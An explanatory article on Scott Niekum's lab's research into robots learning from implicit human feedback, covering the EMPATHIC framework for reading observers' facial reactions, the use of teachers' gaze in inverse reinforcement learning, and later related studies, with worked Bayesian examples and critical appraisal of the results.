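# Scott Niekum on learning from implicit human feedback and human gaze

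## Why learn from signals that people do not mean to send?

Learning from implicit human feedback is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot or software agent learns a task from things people do anyway, such as pulling a face, changing their tone of voice or looking at an object before reaching for it. Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, worked on the subject mostly while running a robotics lab at the University of Texas at Austin. Of these signals, the lab mainly studied the facial reactions of people watching an agent work and the eye movements of people showing a robot how to do something.

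One of the opening examples in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is a person scowling at a robot vacuum. The owner is not trying to tell the vacuum anything, but the scowl contains information about how well it is doing. A vacuum with a camera and some way of interpreting faces could learn from the scowl that its last manoeuvre was a bad one, without any teaching effort from the owner.

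### Telling an agent what to do

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It needs a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and so defines what the agent should try to achieve. The agent learns a policy, a rule that tells it which action to take in each situation. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. It is written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead adds 8.1 to the return.

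This works well when someone can write the reward function down. A video game, for example, keeps score, and agents trained on such scores can beat human players. But *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang, Short and Niekum, 2020) notes that even experts find it difficult to design reward functions by hand for complex tasks. If the vacuum's maker rewards it only for collecting dirt, it has no reason to steer around the cat's water bowl or keep quiet at night. The maker can add a rule for each of these problems, but will not anticipate all of them.

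Imitation learning avoids the hand-written rule because the agent learns the task from demonstrations. One version, behavioural cloning, trains a network to copy the demonstrator by raising the probability it gives to the action the person took in each recorded situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a policy for it. Behavioural cloning is simpler, but it has no model of what the person was trying to achieve. An inferred reward function typically generalises better to new situations, according to Saran and Short.

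Demonstrations take time, though. Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, had people teach a robot two small household tasks. A demonstration took between 1.5 and about 25 seconds when people used their own hands, and 2 to 7 minutes when they had to move the robot's arm through the task. Ratings and button presses don't require a demonstration, but someone still has to pay attention and give them.

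A demonstration may also leave unclear what the person wanted. *Human Gaze Assisted Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Saran and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who slows down because a pedestrian has appeared. The recording contains the street scene and the braking. The learner has to work out which of the many things in the scene caused the driver to brake, and if it wrongly picks a parked van, it will brake for parked vans.

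### Reactions and gaze

Explicit feedback is information that a person gives an agent on purpose, such as a demonstration, a rating or a button press. Implicit feedback is information in a person's natural behaviour that the person does not intend as instruction. A frown can be either, depending on the person's intention. Cui and colleagues use "implicit feedback" somewhat more narrowly, for evaluative signals that people naturally give off around others. Other researchers have used it for quite different things, including a trainer's silence.

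Facial reactions are evaluative in this sense because they come from someone watching the agent and concern what it has just done or seems about to do. A learning algorithm can therefore treat a reaction much like a rating, provided it can work out what the expression means and which event prompted it. Both are difficult, because a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and a reaction can come before an event or follow it after a variable delay.

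With gaze, the roles are reversed, and the person demonstrates the task while the agent records, so there may be no agent behaviour to evaluate yet. The person's eyes show what they attend to while acting. In the driving example, a glance at the pedestrian shows why the driver braked, which is unclear from the street scene and the brake pedal alone. The demonstration is still explicit, since the person means to teach, but the eye movements are not meant as a signal.

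Eye movements are likely to be informative. Psychologists who recorded people making tea or moving blocks found that people's eyes go to the objects that matter for the task, and get there before their hands do. But an object that nobody looks at may still matter, because people can also attend to something they are holding in mind without looking at it.

### The case for using them

The main argument in these papers is that learning from unintended signals asks little or no extra effort of people. People react to machines whether or not the machines are learning, so Cui and colleagues treat these reactions as requiring no extra effort from the user. For gaze, the claim is that the learner gets more out of the same number of demonstrations.

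Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to be less informative than explicit feedback over the same amount of time, and perhaps harder to interpret correctly. They present it as a complement to deliberate teaching, most useful where explicit feedback is sparse or missing. The case for implicit feedback then has to rest on volume, because the signal is weak but continues after the owner has stopped rating anything.

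In one small study, people teaching a robot talked even when nobody asked them to, but less than people who were asked to narrate. Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, recorded people as they taught a robot arm to open a box and cut a wooden banana. They asked half of the participants to narrate, and told the other half only that the robot could watch and listen. Among people moving the robot's arm, the narrators talked during about 72% of the demonstration and the others during about 28%. Among people using their own hands, the figures were 90% and 58%. The researchers had expected both groups to talk for similar amounts of time. The sample was only 18 people after exclusions, and talking time does not measure how much information the speech carried.

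These signals require no attention from the user, but recording them requires equipment. In the 2019 gaze study, participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and for each task the researchers had to drop 4 of 20 people because of noisy or missing data. They acknowledged that end users may not always have such equipment.

Some later researchers have treated implicit feedback as a complement to explicit feedback. Kate Candon, who works on human-robot interaction, recalled in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) starting a doctorate planning to study learning from implicit feedback alone, partly out of admiration for work on EMPATHIC. The interview, however, is about using implicit and explicit feedback together.

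### Niekum and the lab's studies

Niekum completed his doctorate at UMass Amherst in 2013 under Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He joined the University of Texas at Austin in 2015 and returned to Amherst in 2022. The face and gaze studies date from his years in Austin. Akanksha Saran, whose doctorate Niekum co-supervised with the roboticist Andrea Thomaz, led most of the work on gaze. Yuchen Cui, another of his doctoral students, led EMPATHIC jointly with Qiping Zhang. The title of Cui's thesis, *Efficient Algorithms for Low-Effort Human Teaching of Robots*, states the motive for this research.

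The series began in 2018 with *Human Gaze Following for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Saran, Majumdar and colleagues, which tested whether a robot can tell what a person is looking at without an eye tracker. The robot had an ordinary depth camera on its head, and a neural network turned the image of the person's face into a 13-by-13 heat map of likely gaze targets. The system added up the heat inside a box around each object on the table, divided the total by the area of the box, and chose the object with the highest score. With ten people sitting across from four objects in a row, it reached an average F1 score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.37 for the network it built on. When the objects were stacked on top of one another, its score fell to 0.35, about level with an older method, so its gaze estimates were still a shaky basis for teaching a robot.

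The 2019 study examined what teachers' gaze reveals about their goals. The paper by Saran and Short came out in 2020 and appeared at a conference the following year. It describes a training method that penalises a network for ignoring parts of the screen that a human player looked at. Also in 2020, Niekum co-wrote the review by Zhang and colleagues, which surveys how researchers in computer vision, language processing, decision-making and robotics had used human gaze. EMPATHIC followed that November, and the study of teachers' speech followed in 2022.

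Saran continued the work on speech without Niekum in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024). Teachers could say only "yes" and "no" to an agent that a hidden second participant was steering. Thirteen of the 14 teachers said the two words at significantly different volumes, and "no" was generally louder. But loudness tracked how good the agent's move had been for only three teachers. The teachers had been told that the agent would listen to how they spoke, and to talk as if to a two-year-old, so their tone was hardly unintended. The study is better evidence for adding tone to explicit feedback than for using tone alone.

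Niekum's own statements connect these signals only loosely with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. An older version of Niekum's homepage at UMass Amherst includes, under the heading of learning from demonstrations and interactions, the questions of how to make sure that inferred objectives are "well-aligned with human desires" and how robots can use "cues like natural language, gestures, and gaze". That section does not mention faces. The current homepage gives alignment with human objectives as the main goal and mentions neither faces nor gaze. Niekum's statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Scott Niekum* page names reward inference from human preferences, performance guarantees and the verification of alignment, but also mentions neither faces nor gaze.

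Niekum's talks support the same conclusion. His curriculum vitae, which runs to early 2024, lists talks back to 2013, and none has faces or gaze in its title. The titles from 2019 onwards are about safe learning, risk, guarantees and human preferences. Knox, a co-author of the original EMPATHIC paper, *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, gave the talk on it at a 2023 workshop on implicit feedback. The case for faces and gaze therefore belongs to the papers and their several authors, and it would be a stretch to call it Niekum's alignment programme.

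In *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, the announcement of a 2024 workshop that Niekum co-organised, Kleine Buening, Sikchi and colleagues argue that most current approaches make "highly questionable assumptions" about what human feedback means. Ratings are open to that criticism, and unintended signals such as scowls are surely more open to it.

### Before EMPATHIC

Work on deliberate feedback came first. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, both later co-authors of EMPATHIC, described TAMER, a framework inspired by clicker training for animals. A person watches the agent and presses buttons to give feedback. TAMER builds an explicit model of that feedback, and the agent learns from the model without any reward from the task itself.

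Several groups then replaced the feedback button with the user's facial expressions. Cui and colleagues describe three of these systems. Vivek Veeriah and colleagues (2016) had an agent learn the value of its actions from the user's expressions, with manual negative feedback as the training signal. Its policy depended only on the face, not on the state of the task. Riku Arakawa and colleagues (2018) used an existing emotion classifier and converted its output into TAMER feedback with a fixed table that they did not tune to the task. Guangliang Li and colleagues (2020) trained a deep network to classify expressions as positive or negative, and their results suggested that an agent can learn from a trainer's face alone. In all three, the experimenters asked people to teach with their faces, so the expressions were explicit feedback.

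*Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) reports that people spontaneously smiled or nodded when a robot behaved correctly and frowned or looked away when it did not. It also reports that some participants were much more expressive than others, and that some of the participants' behaviour did not match the robot's performance.

Cui and colleagues did not tell their participants to teach or react, and they believed EMPATHIC was the first system to try to learn from such people. That claim looks too broad, because *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) had already used people's natural facial reactions to improve a network that draws sketches. It cited a 2016 system by Gordon and colleagues that used users' positive feeling and engagement, as detected from their faces, as its reward. EMPATHIC differs more narrowly in that Cui and colleagues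 trained a model to go directly from faces to reward values, with no explicit feedback at any stage and without showing the model what was happening in the task.

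## Can an agent learn a task from the faces of people watching it?

An agent that learns from faces has to work backwards. A person wants something, sees what the agent does and reacts, and the agent gets only the reaction. Cui and colleagues set this out as a formal problem, learning from implicit human feedback, with eight parts:

⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

Five of these are standard in reinforcement learning: the states S, the actions A, the probabilities T of moving from one state to another, the probability d₀ of starting in each state, and the discount γ. The other three describe the human, H. Rᴴ is the person's reward function, which the agent never sees. Xᴴ is the set of things the agent can observe about the person, such as a second or two of video of their face. Ξ gives the probability of each observation, given what the agent has done and what the person wants. The agent tries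 to maximize expected return, as usual, but under Rᴴ.

If the agent knew Ξ, it could infer what people want from how they react, but nobody can write down how a person with given wishes will react to a given crash. EMPATHIC instead learns to predict rewards from reactions, in two stages. In stage 1, the researchers pick a task whose rewards they know, film people watching an agent attempt it, and train a reaction mapping, a model that turns a short recording of a face into probabilities over reward values. In stage 2, the agent attempts a task whose rewards it does not know and uses the mapping to interpret the face of whoever is watching.

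### Paying people to care

Stage 1 works only if the observers want what the reward function rewards. Someone who found crashes funny would smile at them, and the mapping would then wrongly link smiles to low reward. Cui and colleagues therefore paid people according to the agent's score.

Their training task was Robotaxi, a game in which a small bus drives around an 8-by-8 grid. It gets +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car. Each of the 17 observers started with $12 in poker chips and spent $4 per session to lease a taxi. They won or lost a dollar for every point the taxi gained or lost, and at the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card. The taxi was deliberately programmed to drive badly. After every pickup or crash, it headed for a randomly selected type of object, so it went after parked cars about as often as passengers. The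 researchers told the observers only that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes".

Before training a network, the six authors tried to rank the game's three objects from best to worst themselves, by watching the observers' faces next to a version of the game that hid the objects behind coloured squares. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random guessing averages 0. Three objects make three pairs, so getting two right and one wrong scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

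The authors averaged 0.21, equivalent to ordering about 60% of the pairs correctly. One scored 0.57, the only score significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests, and another scored below zero. The faces contained information about the rewards, but most of the authors could infer little of it, even though they had designed the study.

To map reactions to rewards, Cui and colleagues ran the videos through OpenFace, an existing program that tracks head position and the activity of facial muscles, such as those that raise the brows or pull down the corners of the mouth. They also computed how fast the head was moving back and forth, to detect nods and shakes. A small neural network used these features over a short window to estimate the probability of each of the three rewards. The best window they found began at the event, so the output always arrives with a delay. The training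 penalised the network for giving the true reward a low probability, and penalised it more heavily for getting the sign wrong. Another penalty trained it to recognise gestures that two of the authors had labelled by hand.

Cui and colleagues deliberately left the task's states and actions out of the network's input, because a mapping that depends only on the face can in principle transfer to another task. A network that was also shown the taxi hitting a car might learn only that cars are bad, which wouldn't help a robot sort rubbish. The drawback is that the network's input doesn't include what the person is reacting to.

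### From a face to a belief about the task

In stage 2 of Robotaxi, the agent knows that the three objects are worth +6, −1 and −5 in some order, but not which is which. There are six possible assignments. The agent starts by giving each a probability of 1/6 and then updates with Bayes' rule:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

Here m is an assignment, q is the event and x is the reaction. For each assignment, the agent looks up the event's reward under that assignment, then multiplies the assignment's current probability by the probability that the mapping gives to that reward. It then rescales the six results so they add up to 1.

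Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi hits a parked car and the mapping gives probabilities of 0.5 for −5, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for +6. In the correct assignment, parked cars are worth −5, so its probability rises from 0.17 to 0.25. The taxi then picks up a passenger, and the mapping gives 0.6 for +6, 0.25 for −1 and 0.15 for −5. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.6 gives 0.15 for the correct assignment. Dividing that by 0.365, the sum of the products for all six assignments, raises its probability to 0.41.

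| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the crash | After the pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Neither reaction was clear, but the two assignments that make passengers the best object together already have about two thirds of the probability, which is enough for the taxi to go after passengers.

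The update assumes that reactions have the same distribution whichever assignment is true, or P(x | m) = P(x). Cui and colleagues justify this by saying that the person sees the reward. The assumption seems reasonable for the stage 1 taxi, which chased all three objects equally often, so its observers would have seen a similar mix of good and bad events under any assignment. But a learning taxi chases whichever object is best under its current belief. If that belief is wrong, its observer sees mostly crashes and presumably frowns more, so the distribution of reactions depends on the true assignment. It is unclear how much this distorts the belief.

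### How well it worked

Cui and colleagues first tested the mapping on one unseen episode from each of the 17 observers, though the training data included other episodes from the same people. The mapping ranked the three objects better than chance (p = 0.0024), and still did so when trained without the hand-labelled gestures (p = 0.0207). It tended to do badly on the observers whom the researchers had found hard to read.

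They then let a taxi learn live from ten new people. After each event, it updated the probability of each assignment and drove as if the most likely one were true. In nine sessions it earned more than a random policy would. In seven it ended up favouring an assignment that leads to the best behaviour, which a random guess would do about one time in three. In only three sessions, the probabilities ended up concentrated (low entropy) on the two assignments that rank passengers first. In the other seven, the taxi often did the right thing while its probabilities were still widely spread.

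In the last test, the researchers applied the mapping to a real robot arm that was sorting cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original observers each watched seven short episodes. An arm makes many tiny movements to shift one can, and people probably react to the whole action, so the researchers changed the network to output only how positive a face looked. They averaged this score over each episode and then over all the observers. The resulting ranking of eight arm movements matched the true ranking fairly well (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034). This is impressive for a mapping learned from a taxi game, but it required averaging scores from 14 people, and a robot at home may have only one person watching.

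### How far the results go

The live test bears most directly on whether an agent can learn from faces, but it was the least controlled. Because of the pandemic, the researchers tested their friends at home. They did not pay them, and they skipped the practice drive that had shown the original observers how the game worked. They suspected that the lack of pay and practice made the results worse. That may be right, but the friends might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, which could have made the results better.

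The taxi's problem was also far easier than the robot vacuum's. The taxi had only six hypotheses to choose from, and the researchers had picked out the moments that mattered by training the mapping only on those with a non-zero reward. A vacuum would have to infer that its owner was scowling about the water bowl and not about the news.

Cui and colleagues also tried to predict from faces whether an action was optimal and what its advantage was, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in that situation. These networks overfitted and did no better on new data than always guessing the average. The researchers suspected this was because neighbouring moments show almost the same face but can have different labels. This is a serious gap because a crash often results from a turn several steps earlier, and a reward for the crash does not by itself identify that turn.

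Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but did not track good events. Frowns and nods were more useful. Frowns tended to come about a second and a half after bad events, and nods about as long after good ones. Several earlier systems for teaching agents with facial expressions treated every smile as approval, which looks like a mistake on this evidence. Single gestures also did little to distinguish a reward of −1 from one of −5. When the researchers started the agent with various wrong beliefs, the one that swapped those two rewards was the hardest to correct.

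The observers were mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20, who sat in a quiet room with money at stake and no task other than watching. Cui and colleagues warned that a mapping may work badly for people who are underrepresented in the training data, and suggested that training on the individual user could help. They also worried that people could record others' reactions to adverts or political messages without consent, then use the recordings to infer their beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. Anyone who knows that a robot adapts to faces can also steer it by pulling faces, which could do harm in a busy hospital.

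### Adding context and explicit feedback

Kate Candon's work at Yale shows that a mapping from people's reactions to their preferences is less accurate when it ignores the task. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (2023), Candon, Chen and colleagues used webcams to film 194 people playing Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. In one game the partner came over to help early, and in the other it cleared its own side first. The researchers then tried to predict which partner each person preferred, if either. With survey answers alone, one standard type of classifier reached an F1 score of 0.50, compared with at most 0.33 for guessing. Adding face and head movements raised the score to 0.56, and adding events from the game raised it to 0.60.

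The gain from faces is small, and some of it may be luck, because each figure is the best of several versions of the model and there were more versions to choose from when faces were included. Every model compared also had people's survey answers, including how much they liked the partner's behaviour, which is close to asking them the question directly.

In the interview with AIhub, Candon described a clip from this study in which a player suddenly looks confused and upset. An alien had just hit the player's ship, and she had lost a life for the first time. A mapping with only her face as input would probably have counted her expression as a complaint about the partner. Candon gave up on using implicit feedback alone after this study, because it had turned out to be "just so hard".

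People's faces may also become less expressive as an interaction goes on, which would weaken the case for implicit feedback, since that case depends on having a lot of it. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, found signs of this in recordings of people interacting with robots, including 72 who each played six games with a small humanoid. Explicit feedback has a similar problem. In the ten seconds after the humanoid reminded people to rate it, they pressed the feedback keys at a rate of about 20 times a minute in the third game, but 14 in the fourth.

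Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested combining implicit and explicit feedback with people making pizzas alongside a robot arm. Qiping Zhang, who co-led EMPATHIC, is a co-author. The explicit feedback was button presses, and the implicit feedback was what people did with the ingredients rather than their facial expressions. If someone puts the cheese on before the sauce, the robot can infer that it should pass the cheese first. The method assumes that people's own actions reflect the same preferences they have for the robot's actions. In simulation, the error in the estimated preferences was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.25 with button presses alone and 0.24 with actions alone.

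With 21 real people, the errors were much larger, at 0.85, 1.01 and 0.91, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers also calculated that a robot using these estimates would make a move against the person's preferences 36% of the time with both kinds of feedback and 33% with actions alone, so the buttons did not help on that measure.

### Reading the brain instead

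*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses an involuntary signal called error-related potentials, which are electrical responses in the brain when a person notices a mistake, detected by electrodes on the scalp. According to the paper, earlier systems wasted information by reducing this response to a yes or no, and many of them needed calibration for each user.

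The results so far are modest. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a decoder estimates the probability that an observer sees the robot's current action as an error, and the robot gets this as an extra reward. The success rate was 0.22 with the ordinary task reward alone, and between 0.14 and 0.37 with the brain signal, depending on its weight. The spread around each of these figures was 0.3 or more, so it is unclear whether the signal helped. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) explores measurements of blood flow in the brain as a complement, partly because the electrical signals are brief and easily disturbed. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses such measurements to train a robot from a limited set of recordings. These methods all require people to wear sensors,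 which removes much of the appeal of feedback that takes no effort to give.

### Known rewards without faces

The recipe of stage 1, training on behaviour for which the rewards are known, returns in a more general form in work that Niekum co-wrote. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, start from a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. It says that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how their wants turn into behaviour. Someone who walks past a café may dislike coffee, or may not have noticed the café. Most methods simply assume an answer to the second question, for instance that people act almost optimally. Schwarzer and colleagues instead collect many tasks with known rewards, together with examples of behaviour for each, and train a network to go straight from behaviour to reward. The training minimises

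E[ L( g(S, f(T₁, …, T_N)), R(S) ) ]

The network f condenses N recordings of behaviour, T₁ to T_N, into a description of the task. The network g takes that description and a state S and predicts the reward there, and L measures how far the prediction is from the true reward R(S). EMPATHIC's mapping can only pick one of three rewards for the current event, whereas this model predicts a reward for any state, including states that aren't in the recordings. But it needs the state as an input, so it lacks a hoped-for advantage of EMPATHIC's mapping, which is that it could be reused for quite different tasks.

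Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method does as well as the behaviour allows. The predicted reward converges to the average of all the reward functions that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. Because a return is a sum of rewards, the policy that is best for this average also has the highest expected return. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training. For faces, the last assumption would mean that tired owners at home react the same way as paid students in a laboratory.

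The experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one, the recordings showed the arm reaching towards the place where an object should go but never picking the object up. The method inferred rewards from these gestures, and a new policy trained on those rewards moved the object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The method could also learn from an arm that consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was regular enough to reverse.

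It needed 1,280 training tasks for this, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 states with known rewards. On a harder set of recordings for the same task, cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 known states each left the arm almost where it started. When the known states did not cover everything the arm might try, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the new policy exploited.

All the demonstrators were programs, and the simulator supplied the true rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues call extending the method to estimated rewards an important open problem, and they list facial expressions, citing EMPATHIC, as one possible source of the estimates. Training would then use reward labels inferred from faces, so errors in reading the faces would affect what the model learned.

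## What does a teacher's gaze reveal about the goal?

Someone puts a ladle on a table between a yellow bowl and a red plate. A robot watching this cannot tell whether the goal was to put the ladle to the right of the bowl or to the left of the plate, because both describe the same spot. If somebody then moves the bowl to the far end of the table, the robot has to know which object the ladle belongs next to.

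In their 2019 study, Saran and colleagues used this task to test whether a teacher's gaze reveals the goal. Half of the 20 participants had worked with a robot arm before. Eye-tracking glasses recorded each participant's gaze 50 times a second. Each participant taught the robot both by guiding its arm and by doing the task by hand in front of its camera, which the researchers call a video demonstration. In a second task, participants poured pasta from two cups into two bowls.

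### What the teachers looked at

The researchers first reduced the recordings to fixations, which are periods when the eyes rest on one place, usually for 100 to 500 milliseconds. They discarded very fast eye movements and then checked the colours within 100 pixels of the point of gaze. If one object's colour filled most of that circle for more than 100 milliseconds, they counted a fixation on that object. This worked because each object had a clearly different colour, unlike the objects in most kitchens.

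People spent most of their time looking at objects involved in the task. In video demonstrations of pouring, novices looked at the object each step was about at least 70% of the time during that step, and experts at least 75%. For example, they looked at the green cup while reaching for it and at the red bowl while pouring into it.

Gaze was messier when people guided the arm, because they kept glancing at the gripper. Across all the pouring demonstrations, they made 12 times as many gaze shifts between objects as in the videos, partly because guiding the arm takes much longer.

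In the ladle task, people looked longer at whichever object the instruction mentioned, the plate or the bowl. The difference was significant for video demonstrations and for novices guiding the arm, but not for experts guiding it. However, participants had just heard or read an instruction naming one of the objects, and that alone may have drawn their eyes to it. People who decide for themselves where to put the ladle might show a weaker preference.

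### From looking times to a reward function

To turn looking times into a goal, Saran and colleagues extended Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This method applies Bayes' rule to candidate reward functions, as EMPATHIC did, but the evidence comes from demonstrations instead of faces:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function and D is the set of demonstrations. P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before the demonstrations. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that someone who wanted what R rewards would have acted this way. The method assumes that people usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes:

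P(D | R) = ∏ exp(k · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(k · Q(s, b))

The product runs over every recorded situation s and action a, and the sum runs over all the actions b that the demonstrator could have taken. Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible, if R were the true reward function. k represents the demonstrator's competence. If k is 0, all actions are equally likely, and if k is large, the demonstrator almost always picks the best one.

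For the ladle, the reward function scores each possible position x on the table:

R(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · exp(−‖x − pᵢⱼ‖² / σᵢ²)

Every object i has five reference points pᵢⱼ, one at its centre and four around it. Each point adds reward that peaks there and fades with distance, and the weight wᵢⱼ sets the height of the peak. "Right of the bowl" therefore corresponds to large weights on the two points to the bowl's right.

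The points to the right of the bowl and those to the left of the plate both lie near the gap where the ladle went. Reward functions that favour either pair explain the demonstration about equally well, so the likelihood cannot separate them. Saran and colleagues therefore made the prior depend on gaze. For each object, they added up the five weights to get a total wᵢ and measured the looking time fᵢ. They then compared the objects in pairs:

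P(R | G) = −Σ Iᵢⱼ · fᵢ / fⱼ

G is the gaze data. Iᵢⱼ is 1 if the person looked longer at object i but R gives more weight to object j, and 0 otherwise. A reward function thus loses probability whenever its ranking of two objects disagrees with their looking times. As printed, the formula is never above zero, so it cannot be a probability, but it makes sense as a log probability, up to a constant.

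Suppose someone looked at the bowl for 3 seconds and at the plate for 1 (these numbers are invented). A reward function that favours the bowl gets no penalty. One that favours the plate gets a score of −3, and if that score is a logarithm, its prior probability is multiplied by e⁻³, leaving it at about 5% of the other's. The learner can thus use gaze to tell which object matters and the ladle's position to tell which side of it.

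Small differences in gaze time have a large effect in the formula. The ratio is used only when fᵢ is larger than fⱼ, so it is always above 1. If a teacher looked at the bowl for 1.01 seconds and the plate for 1 second, the plate's probability would fall to little more than a third of the bowl's, even though a difference that small could easily be noise.

### How much gaze helped

Saran and colleagues had a simulated robot use the most probable reward function, inferred with and without gaze, to place the ladle in 100 new arrangements of the bowl and plate. They measured the policy loss, which is how much less reward the robot earned than the best possible placement, according to the true instruction.

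| Demonstrations | Instruction | Loss without gaze | Loss with gaze | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 videos | Bowl | 0.678 | 0.046 | 93% |
| 5 videos | Plate | 0.036 | 0.021 | 42% |
| 5 guiding the arm | Bowl | 0.619 | 0.329 | 47% |
| 5 guiding the arm | Plate | 0.081 | 0.032 | 60% |
| 1 video | Bowl | 0.486 | 0.098 | 80% |
| 1 video | Plate | 0.184 | 0.120 | 35% |
| 1 guiding the arm | Bowl | 0.073 | 0.043 | 41% |
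| 1 guiding the arm | Plate | 0.666 | 0.225 | 66% |

Saran and colleagues' headline figure, an improvement of up to 67%, is the average of the first two reductions. It gives equal weight to a fall of 0.632 and a fall of 0.015, so it gives little information about either.

Without gaze, the robot did much better on one instruction than on the other in every pair, and the better one was not always the same. The learner had no way to tell the two goals apart, so it seems to have settled on one object more or less arbitrarily. Averaged over the two instructions, the loss without gaze was between 0.33 and 0.37 in all four cases, so five ambiguous demonstrations were no better than one. With gaze, the average was between 0.03 and 0.18. Gaze helped most where the learner would otherwise have picked the wrong object.

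The benefit was smaller when the researchers used gaze to recognise which step of the pouring task a person was on. They trained two neural networks on images from the camera in the glasses, then added the gaze position. On video demonstrations, one network's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.9%, but the other's rose only from 87.0% to 87.6%. When people guided the arm, both gained about 1 percentage point. The camera turns with the head, so the images may already have indicated roughly where the person was looking.

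Both tasks were simple, and the new arrangements were simulated, though the people were real. The true reward functions also weighted the same reference points as the candidates, which makes them easier to recover than a real person's wishes would be. The study's ethics rules do not allow the original recordings to be released, so others cannot check the results on them. The code that Saran, Short and colleagues published comes with dummy data instead.

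### Does looking longer mean that an object matters more?

The gaze prior depends on people looking longest at what matters most for the goal, which they don't always do. Someone may watch a full glass only to avoid knocking it over. Looking time also doesn't show whether the ladle should go near an object or stay away from it.

The teaching equipment can also change where people look. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2025), eight of the participants moved a fork or spoon to a cup or a knife rest using their bare hands, a handheld gripper, a robot arm they moved directly, and a pair of robot arms in which the second copied the first at a distance. Their gaze was closer to the goal object than to the gripper less often when they used the pair of arms. They could not feel what the distant gripper was doing, so they probably had to watch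 it.

This affected what a robot learned. Ishida and colleagues trained networks to predict gaze from each kind of recording, then trained a robot on images that were clear only around the predicted point of gaze. On a cluttered table, the robot picked up the fork in 19% of trials with no gaze data, 69% with gaze recorded while people used their bare hands, and 0% with gaze recorded while they used the pair of arms. Each figure comes from only 16 trials, but the gap is large. Asking people to look at the task objects moved their gaze back towards the goal, but gaze that follows an instruction is no longer an unintended signal. In a second experiment with headsets, the request also increased people's workload.

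Some recent systems avoid the problem by treating gaze as pointing. In *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user looks at an object and says a keyword, and a humanoid robot acts on that object. The robot chose the right object in 93% of trials, compared with 68% for the best system that used verbal descriptions, even though the descriptions were as specific as possible. This feedback is explicit because users know the robot will act on their gaze. Zuo and colleagues still list wandering gaze as a limitation.

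Gaze adds less when a machine already has a good view of the scene. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HEIR*, recorded 17 people asking a robot for help around the house and tested whether an AI model could work out what they meant. With the robot's own cameras, the model located the objects correctly 54.9% of the time. Video from the user's glasses raised this to 71.1%, and adding the measured gaze raised it to 77.7%. Assuming instead that people looked at the middle of the picture gave 71.4%, so the eyes provided information beyond the direction of the head.

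### Cameras and microphones instead of glasses

Saran and colleagues suggested in 2019 that ordinary cameras could eventually replace the glasses. Their 2018 system, which estimates gaze from the robot's camera, was far from able to do so. It handled 7 to 15 images a second, so a short fixation might appear in only one or two. Its test was also much easier than a real demonstration, because people stared at one object for five seconds at a time and the objects stood about 15 inches apart. Even so, it tended to favour large objects, and when the objects were scattered over the table it did slightly worse than the network it built on (F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.61). It was better at detecting whether someone was looking at the robot itself, scoring 0.72 for seated people and 0.74 for standing ones.

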